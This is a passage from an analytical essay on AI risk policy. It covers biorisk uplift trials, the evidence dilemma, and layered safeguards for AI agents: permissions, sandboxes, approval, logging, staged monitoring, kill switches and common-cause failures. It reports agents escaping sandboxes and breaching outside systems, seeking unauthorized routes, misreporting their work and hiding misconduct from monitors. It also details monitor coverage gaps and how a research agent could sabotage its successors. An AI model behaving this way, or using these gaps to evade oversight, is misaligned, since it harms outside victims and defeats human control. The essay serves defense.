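The models may still have helped despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that they calculate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

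Smaller differences favored the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, 21 of the 22 intermediate steps were reached by more of its members, and it finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is suggestive at best. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

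The models are also old by now. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to find out why the models hadn't helped more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many people had failed at a step done on a computer, before their manual skill could matter. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task, but only 29 had gone on to use a combination and method that could work. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

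Bad advice from the models explains part of the null result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial still might not find a large effect, because the 31 others who requested materials might have failed in the lab anyway. AI already appears to have a large effect on purely digital work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet.

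Researchers disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against biological misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on this protection, because they think the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no one has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help, and that people with the motive for one rarely have the expertise.

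Newer trials haven't settled the matter. Reflection, an AI developer, compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3 in a trial where novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but it also reports that the trial had few participants and one large outlier, which is weak support for such a firm conclusion. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

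The claim that agents can already do severe harm is well supported for cyberattacks but unproven for biological weapons. The danger from cyberattacks is enough to support the argument for acting before systems are superhuman, but it justifies spending on network security much more clearly than restricting what biologists can ask a chatbot.

### The evidence dilemma

The biology trial began in June 2025, its results came out the following February, and the explanation of those results came out in November 2026. Anyone who wanted clear evidence before acting would have waited over sixteen months, and by then developers had replaced all the models.

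People have to research and prepare safeguards against severe harm before they have clear evidence of the abilities that could cause it. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. When a harm is minor, a developer can release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it, but Shah and colleagues argue that severe harm is too serious to handle this way. Acting early is also risky, because people may spend money on the wrong safeguard or on a danger that never arrives.

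Waiting for clear evidence of a dangerous capability before building a safeguard is safe only if building it takes no longer than the time between that evidence and the first severe harm.

Estimates of B are rough. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) states that most safety practices require more than two years of preparation. Its recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, so the figure is better treated as a judgment than a measurement. It also can't apply to every practice, since a company can turn on better logging in an afternoon, while protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service could take many years.

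The warning time seems to be shrinking. AISI tracks an 80% time horizon, like METR's, for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Over the two years that Clymer and colleagues allow for preparation, these rates would multiply the horizon by

2^(24/8) = 8 and 2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34.

AISI warns against treating its curve as a forecast, and the two models it tested next were above even the faster trend. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If the first clear evidence comes from a closed model, defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download something similar, which is enough time to patch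 servers but not to redesign a hospital's network.

Perhaps people can act on forecasts instead of waiting for clear evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the latest models are in line with long-term trends. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that scores on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and who were largely right. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability.

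Forecasts of ability are also easier than forecasts of how people will use it. Before the biology trial, experts and successful forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both rates and got the direction of the difference wrong. If forecasts of ability are good, there is reason to start preparing when they point to danger. The harm itself may still be hard to predict, which is a reason to prefer safeguards that are useful against many kinds of harm.

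Shah and colleagues respond to the evidence dilemma by planning only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale and putting off the more speculative ones. They assume that general ability will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it, so developers can test and correct their approach as they go. They don't assume that progress will be slow, though, because many small steps could fit into a few months if AI speeds up research.

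### Learning from small accidents

A serious objection to early action is that institutions learn things from small accidents that they cannot learn from forecasts. Engineers learned much of what they know about safety from failures, and safeguards designed before anything has gone wrong often protect against the wrong thing. The experts' wrong guesses about the biology trial fit this view. A visible accident can also create political will when years of warnings have not. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, thinks an event such as an AI system escaping could push governments to act, although he favors preparing in advance.

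There is a lot of truth in this. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it had begun isolating agents more strictly and monitoring their entire records. It attributes these steps to the model's greater abilities, but the attack on Hugging Face probably made them easier to justify.

Learning from accidents works only if small ones come before serious ones and someone notices and understands them. OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but it fixed individual flaws without recognizing the pattern. Todd warns that people get used to abilities that would have alarmed them a few years earlier. They can then take an accident that does little damage as evidence that nothing bad will happen.

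The accident that teaches the lesson can also do too much harm. Todd describes losing control of a sufficiently powerful autonomous system as "a mistake that can only be made once". Current agents are mostly below that level, so their accidents are still survivable and institutions can learn from them. But an institution can learn only from accidents it detects, which requires logs, monitoring and a way for victims to report problems to be in place beforehand. Anyone who wants to learn from small accidents therefore has reason to want at least those safeguards early.

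### Agents that help build their successors

Developers already use agents to write code, run experiments and test other models. Clymer and colleagues describe what could go wrong if such an agent had goals its developer didn't intend. It could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in its successor's synthetic training data. It could falsify the results of safety experiments or insert bugs that delay them. If the developer relied on it to judge another model, it could fail to report bad behavior. A disloyal employee could cause similar damage by directing the agents.

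The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face faced a mild version of the judging problem when they relied on one of the suspect models to analyze the transcripts.

How much this matters depends on whether people find the damage. Suppose that a compromised agent passes its fault on to the next generation with probability r, and that the same probability applies each time. The expected number of compromised generations, including the original one, is then

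1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

If developers catch the fault half the time, r is 0.5 and the expected number is two. If they catch it one time in ten, r is 0.9 and the number is ten. These values are invented, and r could well change from one generation to the next, since a more capable agent might hide a fault better or the developer might look harder. But the formula shows why a modest improvement in checking can make a large difference when each system helps build the next.

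People who think only superhuman systems matter also have a reason to act now. If today's agents do much of the work on those systems, an early fault could persist. Todd similarly argues that before AI starts to accelerate its own development, people need confidence in the systems that exist at that time, because developers will use them to build and align the next generation.

Clymer and colleagues mostly describe what could happen, which weakens this premise. They expect the danger by the time agents automate most of a developer's internal research, which they define as the point when the developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers use models mainly as assistants doesn't settle whether the company has reached that point, since losing a good assistant can reduce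 productivity as much as losing many staff.

An agent that struggles with open-ended research may also lack the skill to corrupt its successor in a way that testing wouldn't catch, which is a fair reason to consider such corruption unlikely for now. However, corruption doesn't require a clever plan, since an agent that cheats on its experiments because training rewarded cheating would also leave its developer with false results.

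Clymer and colleagues think automation is unlikely to surprise developers, and recommend strengthening controls gradually as agents take over more of the work. This fits awkwardly with their claim that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. Developers could reconcile the two by starting slow projects now, such as protecting models from theft, and adding checks on research agents as those agents take on more tasks. This premise best supports careful checking of the agents inside AI companies, and gives little reason to restrict an agent that books flights.

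### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI calls for special precautions. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the overarching approach to catastrophic risk should be resilience, a society's ability to absorb damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

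Their case rests on a distinction between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications, according to a notice for one of Narayanan's talks (Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025)). A new model can appear within months, but people and organizations take far longer to change how they work. In his slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and concludes that on catastrophic risk "we have work to do but we're on track".

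If this is right, institutions will have time to adjust, and hasty restrictions could do more harm than the danger they address. For example, a rule that limits powerful models to a few companies could leave everyone else with worse defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage quoted in ayjay's *Arvind Narayanan & Sayash Kapoor*, describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

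The essay's strongest point, that adoption is slow, applies much better to hospitals and banks than to attackers. A hospital has to buy a system, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers, while a criminal only has to download a model. The attack on Hugging Face required no adoption, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about the pace of change in the labor market. But she objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, since effects that start gradually can speed up later. She thinks her view supports some of the same policies as theirs, but for a different reason, which is that slowing down defenders while their adversaries advance is dangerous.

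Resilience and early action overlap considerably. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular security updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. Todd's proposals for pandemics include monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment, which would also help in a natural outbreak. These measures take time to put in place, so people who favor resilience face the evidence dilemma too.

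In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar limits the objection further, reading Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as not extending to laws against the harms of present AI and the more powerful versions that will arrive soon. The scholar's examples include deepfakes and lost jobs, but break-ins by current agents seem to fall into the same category.

So the essay is a weak objection to securing computers and watching agents closely, but a much stronger one to costly measures that make sense only if superhuman systems are near. The remaining disagreement is over irreversible harms, such as deaths in a pandemic, which resilience can't undo the way a backup restores a company's files.

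### Lost benefits and less careful rivals

Safeguards can block useful work, and that loss can be greater than their financial cost. An agent that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Hugging Face lost such help when commercial models refused to analyze the break-in. Shah and colleagues concede that completely removing a dangerous ability from a model may harm useful work too much to be practical.

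The other major drawback of delay is that less careful rivals can catch up. If a careful developer delays a model by six months and open-weight rivals are four to seven months behind, the delay could erase its whole lead. The world would then get nearly the same abilities at about the same time, but from a company with weaker safeguards, and no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The careful developer would also have less money for safety research and less influence over industry standards.

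This is a strong argument against safeguards that require one company to delay, but a weaker one against measures that don't affect a model's release date or quality. OpenAI would have given its rivals little advantage by isolating its test agents properly. And if rivals are going to release dangerous models regardless, patching hospitals' servers becomes more urgent, because a careful developer's restraint can't protect the hospitals.

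Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is one example of what early preparation costs. It will have £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Spending £300 million would break even if it lowered the total chance of a £10 billion loss by three percentage points. The lab is also supposed to speed up the search for medicines, so not all of the money is for safety.

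### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an agent could cause a loss of $10 billion, with a 10% chance each year, and that a safeguard would cut this to 4% for two years. The expected saving is the number of years, times the reduction in the yearly chance, times the loss:

2 × (0.10 − 0.04) × $10 billion = $1.2 billion.

The sum assumes the loss could happen in both years. If it can happen only once, the saving is about $1.12 billion, because the chance of the loss over two years falls from 19% to 7.84%. The difference is small enough that the simpler figure will do.

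Now suppose the safeguard costs $200 million to build and $50 million a year in lost benefits, or $300 million altogether. The net benefit is $900 million, so it is well worth having. Changing one number at a time shows where that answer flips:

| Invented input | Starting value | Value at which the net benefit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Yearly chance without the safeguard, if it still removes 60% of the risk | 10% | 2.5% |
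| Yearly chance with the safeguard | 4% | 8.5% |
| Lost benefits per year | $50 million | $500 million |
| Extra yearly chance of the same loss from a less careful rival | 0 | 4.5 percentage points |
| Delay before the safeguard starts to work | None | About 20 months |

Any one of these numbers would have to change a lot to eliminate the net benefit, but smaller changes in several of them together would be enough. If the loss is $5 billion instead of $10 billion, and the safeguard cuts the yearly chance from 5% to 2%, the expected saving is $300 million and the net benefit disappears. It is not unusual in this field for two estimates to each be too high by a factor of two.

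The example also shows when waiting is better. Suppose people aren't sure that the danger exists, and let q be the chance that it does. Building now has an expected net benefit of 1.2q − 0.3, in billions of dollars. They could instead wait a year, learn the truth, and build only if the danger is real. Waiting has an expected net benefit of 0.35q, because if the danger is real they would get one year of protection, worth $600 million, for $250 million. Waiting is therefore better when q is below about 35%, and in that case the advocates of learning from experience are right.

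But this assumes that a year of waiting settles the question and that the safeguard works as soon as someone decides to build it. The biology trial and its reanalysis took longer than a year and left the question open. If the safeguard also takes a year to build, people who wait a year get no protection during the period.

Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are mostly opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk from AI. A catastrophe meant something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If organizations carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years at 21.5%, or about 4.7% a year if the chance is constant. They put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business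 as usual, and for five of those even with pragmatic safeguards.

Dangerous capabilities were among those five, so even these experts didn't expect such safeguards to bring the yearly figure below about 2.1%. Saeri and colleagues stress that the numbers summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. But for a loss of $100 billion, each percentage point of probability is worth $1 billion, so a $300 million safeguard would pay for itself even if the experts were wrong by a large factor.

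The calculation so far has also counted everyone's losses equally, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard may count only its own. If it would bear a tenth of the $10 billion loss, the safeguard saves it $120 million but costs it $300 million, so it has a financial reason to refuse a safeguard with a net value to society of $900 million. The experts in the survey saw a similar mismatch, judging users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them.

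## Limiting what an agent can reach, change and keep doing

The safeguards that are easiest to justify at this stage come from ordinary computer security, and they help against misuse, unauthorized actions and mistakes. Some keep dangerous things out of an agent's reach, while others limit how much damage is done or how long it lasts when something goes wrong.

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets discovers that its website charges some customers twice. It asks a coding agent to find the fault, fix the code and refund the customers. The agent has to read and run code, download software, change a live website and move money, so each of the main safeguards applies to at least one of these steps.

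### Permissions and identity

The company starts with least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The agent can read the payment code and edit a separate copy, but it can't open the payroll system, change the live website or alter its own permissions. If it later tries to use a system outside its permissions, whether because it is following malicious instructions hidden in a file or because it concludes that the quickest fix lies there, that system will reject its requests. This measure is especially valuable because the company doesn't have to predict why the agent might misbehave. The American intelligence agency NSA (2026) warns that a single compromise does more damage when an agent has too many privileges. SiliconANGLE reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI narrowed some of its own access permissions and removed a number of internal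 applications.

It is hard to know in advance what a task requires. The double charges might come from the seat-reservation system, which the agent can't see. An agent that lacks something it needs may also look for another way to get it, as OpenAI's agents did when files were missing or tasks were impossible. Tight permissions should therefore come with an easy way for the agent to stop, report what it lacks and ask for more access.

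The company also gives the agent its own account instead of letting it borrow a programmer's. The programmer's account can probably reach far more than this job requires. If the two share an account, nobody can tell from the records which of them did what. With separate accounts, the company can cut off the agent without locking out the programmer. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends giving every agent its own credential (a password or digital key) that is narrow in scope, short-lived and easy to revoke.

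Short-lived keys limit the harm from a leak but don't prevent it. If an agent's key expires after an hour and the agent leaks it at a random moment, a thief has half an hour on average to use it. A permanent key stays useful until somebody notices the leak, which can take months. Half an hour is still a long time for an attacker who uses software, and short-lived keys help even less if the agent can keep renewing its own key.

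### A disposable computer and a short list of addresses

The agent works in a sandbox that contains a copy of the code and some fake customer records. It reproduces the double charge there and tries out fixes. If it deletes everything by mistake, the company throws the sandbox away and starts another. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several such barriers, nested around OpenAI's own research. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do. Virtual machines, which imitate separate computers in software, keep the model away from the underlying machine. Network barriers cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.

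When the task ends, the company destroys the sandbox even if nothing went wrong, so the agent can't leave a message, a program or a stolen password there for a later agent to find. This matters because the agents in the July attack built up their capabilities by sharing what each had discovered.

The repair needs a newer version of a payment library, a package of ready-made code. The company lets the agent connect only to the company's code server and a store of packages that staff have already checked. All traffic passes through a gateway that refuses any other destination and records the attempt. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker protection, because it would block only the dangerous addresses that somebody had thought of beforehand.

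The list is only as effective as the equipment that enforces it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment supposed to be isolated. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It also uses teams of its strongest models to look for gaps in its barriers so that staff can close them.

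### Approval, backups and reversible actions

The repaired code passes its tests, and the agent draws up a list of refunds. Refunds are hard to reverse once they reach customers' bank accounts, so the company requires a person to approve them first. If about 400 customers complained and the list has 4,100 names, the approver will probably notice the mistake before any money is sent. But the approver has to see the list itself, because an agent's description of its own work can leave out the important part, as it did in the case of the stranger's wallet.

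If the company only instructs the agent to ask before paying, the safeguard depends on the agent obeying. The company can remove that dependence by having the payment service reject any refund that lacks approval from a human's account.

For actions that the company can reverse, a backup may be enough. Staff copy the order database just before the new code goes live. If the code corrupts the orders, they restore the copy and lose only the orders placed since it was made. With a nightly backup, they could lose up to a day of orders. The agent must have no permission to change or delete the backups, and staff need to have practiced restoring them.

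The company can also make more of the agent's actions reversible, so that fewer of them need a person's approval. It can hold refunds for a day before sending them to the bank, or keep deleted files for a month. But a backup won't help if the agent publishes customers' card numbers, because anyone who copied them will still have them after the company restores its database. The company therefore needs to protect secrets with permissions and network limits, which act before the harm happens.

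### Records, monitoring and shutdown

Throughout the task, the company logs what the agent reads, writes and sends. The logs let staff find out what happened and repair it, though they don't prevent an action. The agent must not be able to alter the logs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI proposed keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can change a saved entry. The ticket company can also check its payment provider's separate record of every refund. TechRadar recommends relying on such records and treating the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than as evidence.

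Good records also prevent overreaction. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organizations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an AI incident reached. If the ticket company can see that one agent changed one file, it doesn't have to close the website.

Monitoring means checking the records for signs of trouble while the agent is still working. For example, an agent repairing the payment code has no reason to search for payroll passwords, so a monitor can raise an alert if it does. Most monitors are AI models, because people can't read everything agents write.

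False alarms are the main difficulty with monitoring, and they are why developers arrange it in stages. Suppose, using invented figures, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 100 would be real. If a second, more careful check kept 95% of the real alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about half of the remaining alerts would be real, and the two checks together would catch 94% of the harmful actions.

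OpenAI's system has such stages. First, simple programs look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Then an AI model reads the agent's recent work, and another investigates suspicious cases in more depth before a person is alerted. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first check to the second, which helps reveal what the first check misses. When OpenAI trains its most advanced models or its employees use Codex, it skips the first check and has a model review the work.

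Training can make a model harder to monitor. If a model loses reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI has observed this effect, so it does not change a model's reward when a monitor flags something during training.

Finally, the company needs a way to stop the agent. Stopping the model prevents it from choosing new actions, but programs it has already started may keep running, and its keys remain valid until someone revokes them. Other agents may be doing the same thing. A proper shutdown covers all of these, and afterwards the refund log shows which customers have already received their money. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down.

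### What governments recommended in May and October

At the start of May 2026, security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* for organizations that use agents, such as the ticket company. According to a summary of the main advice by CISA (2026), the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, organizations should not give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should use several layers of defense, manage identities carefully, monitor continuously and fit agents into their existing security procedures.

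NSA lists five kinds of risk that the guidance covers: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, unwanted behavior, connections between systems that give attackers more ways in, and records too unclear to show who was responsible. The guidance also recommends deploying agents incrementally. For example, the ticket company might let its agent only suggest repairs for the first month, then install them, and later prepare refunds.

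The second guide, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), came out on October 16 and mainly concerns organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. "Super intelligence" in the title is the official term that now covers AI of any kind. The May guidance came out more than five months earlier, although an article in the National Law Review calls the October guide the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. The October guide does add advice on what developers should do when their own agents exceed their limits.

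| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare the organization and its staff | Least privilege, single-use computers, permitted network addresses, drills |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
| Respond | Keep and analyze evidence; limit and shut down the activity | Pausing similar agents, revoking credentials |
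| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Replaying the incident against the improved controls |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims |

The first practice includes most of the measures in the ticket example. Developers who follow it also design their controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them. This is a significant change from designing against accidents, because an agent can search for the weakest point in the controls.

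The later practices respond to problems that became obvious in the summer. The July investigators depended on a suspect model. To avoid this, developers should have people confirm the main facts of an incident and cross-check them with models from a different family. If an incident happens during training, the developer should recover in a way that doesn't reinforce the bad behavior or make it harder to detect later.

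The guide also defines a control incident, which is much the same as an unauthorized action. In a control incident, one or more agents do something significant that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, and this compromises the operator's limits on a task or the means by which people oversee it. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. An event can be both a control incident, which has an AI system as its source, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which has a computer system as its target. Sending money without permission is a control incident even if the agent hasn't broken into anything.

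The limits on an agent can be explicit or implicit. Including implicit limits makes sense because nobody can list every forbidden action. For example, if an agent deleted the only copy of an archive, its operator could argue that keeping the archive was an implicit condition of the task. But a developer that wants to report few incidents can interpret its implicit limits narrowly.

### Victims outside the laboratory

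The Mitiga executive praises the October guide but complains that it neglects the people affected by agents' unauthorized actions. Writing in TechRadar, he counts about 30 cases of such actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The victims included an Australian government health portal, and none of them was training or testing an agent at the time. He therefore thinks the guide addresses the wrong audience, or at least too small a one. His company would benefit if more organizations worried about this, but the pattern he describes fits the public record.

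He also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes cases in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent. The agencies exclude these cases because investigators need to know whether to fix the agent's own tendencies or improve its resistance to attackers. But the distinction makes no difference to a company whose data an agent has stolen. Similarly, the guide tells developers to revoke credentials they control, but victims have to revoke any keys that an agent took from their systems.

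The guide does consider victims. It recommends that developers open channels for outsiders to report incidents and notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including those whose systems the agents used only to reach someone else. But it doesn't advise victims on how to protect themselves before they are notified.

Such notices can take months to arrive. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about its agents' breach after 84 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia. Many organizations keep their security logs for only 90 days. Under that policy, a victim notified after 84 days has six days before it starts losing the relevant records, and one that learns after four months has already lost a month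 of them. Keeping logs for a year is a cheap remedy.

Both guides are voluntary, but the National Law Review article predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. Insurers and courts might then put some pressure on developers to follow them.

### An alert within 30 minutes

There is little public evidence of how well these safeguards work against capable agents, and most of it comes from OpenAI. On October 29, the company published the results of a test that replayed the recorded activity from July with its expanded monitoring switched on. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

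That is encouraging, since 30 hours would be ample time to stop a test. But the result doesn't show how the July safeguards performed, because OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behavior were off during those tests. OpenAI had also already studied the attack in detail when it expanded the system, so we would expect the system to catch it, and this success is only limited evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar behavior. OpenAI hasn't published detection rates, and no outsider has validated the replay.

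An alert is also useful only if someone stops the agents, which OpenAI's staff didn't do after the alert in June. As of October 29, only alerts from the training of the most advanced models could wake someone at any hour. Because of false alarms, OpenAI limited alerts about most other activity to working hours and turned them off for its employees' use of Codex. An alert that arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday could go unread until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later, which is more than twice the 30-hour lead. The July attack took place during a test, not training, so alerts about it could well have been limited to working hours, and the breach began early on a Saturday.

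METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood before July 21 and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI had earlier put the unmonitored share of its internal coding traffic below 0.1%, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The two figures may not cover exactly the same traffic or period, but the gap is large enough that outsiders should check a developer's estimate of its own coverage. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses, but the testers did not evaluate its later changes.

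### A stop within 35 seconds

On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models in its research. Each research job, such as a training run or a test, gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the program that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the program refuses the request. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put this check in the programs that run its models because many people write the code for individual experiments, and that code changes constantly. Even a job with faulty code can't get more output after the order takes effect.

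If Control Room breaks down, the programs refuse all requests until it returns, so an attacker can't free an agent by disabling Control Room. When staff stop one job, the others continue, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. A mistaken stop therefore interrupts only one experiment, which makes it easier for staff to act on a suspicion.

OpenAI's statement, which Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) reproduces in English, promises to halt output within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene". The delay arises because the system stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the number of requests. But the time that matters for harm is

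total time = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop.

In the September incident, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The agent therefore had about 165 minutes to act. A switch that stops a run in 35 seconds would not, alone, have shortened that much if staff had taken just as long to decide.

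Control Room could help more if the monitor could order a stop without waiting for a person, which OpenAI permits in serious cases. In August, OpenAI described a rule that would halt a process if staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. As of October 29, OpenAI was still working on such a safeguard.

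The 35-second figure also refers only to stopping the model's output. The surrounding program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, so commands the agent has already issued could still take effect. A 35-second shutdown could interrupt an attack that unfolds over days, but a payment or deletion may finish first. The system covers research, while OpenAI's public products have separate means of shutdown. OpenAI hasn't published independent results, how many times it has used Control Room, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

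### When several safeguards fail together

No single safeguard is reliable enough, so security engineers use several and hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a stolen administrator password that opens the sandbox, the logs and the shutdown system. Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from such a shared fault. The shared fault then occurs 1% of the time, and each safeguard fails separately 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is about

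0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or 1.1%.

That is almost 11 times the first answer, although each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p, where a fraction β of the failures share a cause, the chance is approximately βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. The first term doesn't shrink as the number of safeguards grows:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
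|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A fourth safeguard barely helps here. Halving the share of failures that the safeguards have in common would cut the chance that all three fail from 1.07% to about 0.59%. A developer should therefore make its existing safeguards more independent of each other before adding another.

In practice, a single cause often weakens several safeguards. In July, agents exploited weaknesses in research infrastructure shared by many of OpenAI's jobs, which undermined their isolation from both the internet and one another. In Anthropic's tests, according to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. That mistake removed the network barrier and gave the models a reason to treat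 real companies as imaginary. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots.

Separation means that the safeguards don't all depend on the same password, service, supplier or assumption. The ticket company could keep its backups with a different provider, let one employee approve refunds while another controls the logs, and use a monitor from a different developer than the agent's. It should also test all the safeguards together, because testing each one separately doesn't measure how often they fail at the same time.

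Even the corrected figure may be too optimistic, because an agent can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, a 0.1% chance per attempt becomes about 10% overall, and a 1.07% chance becomes about 66%. Real attempts also aren't independent, because a wrong setting stays wrong until someone corrects it, and an agent that finds it can use it again or tell others. The 10% failure rate in the example is therefore meaningful only if the developer measured it against agents that were looking for gaps.

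### Tired approvers and blocked work

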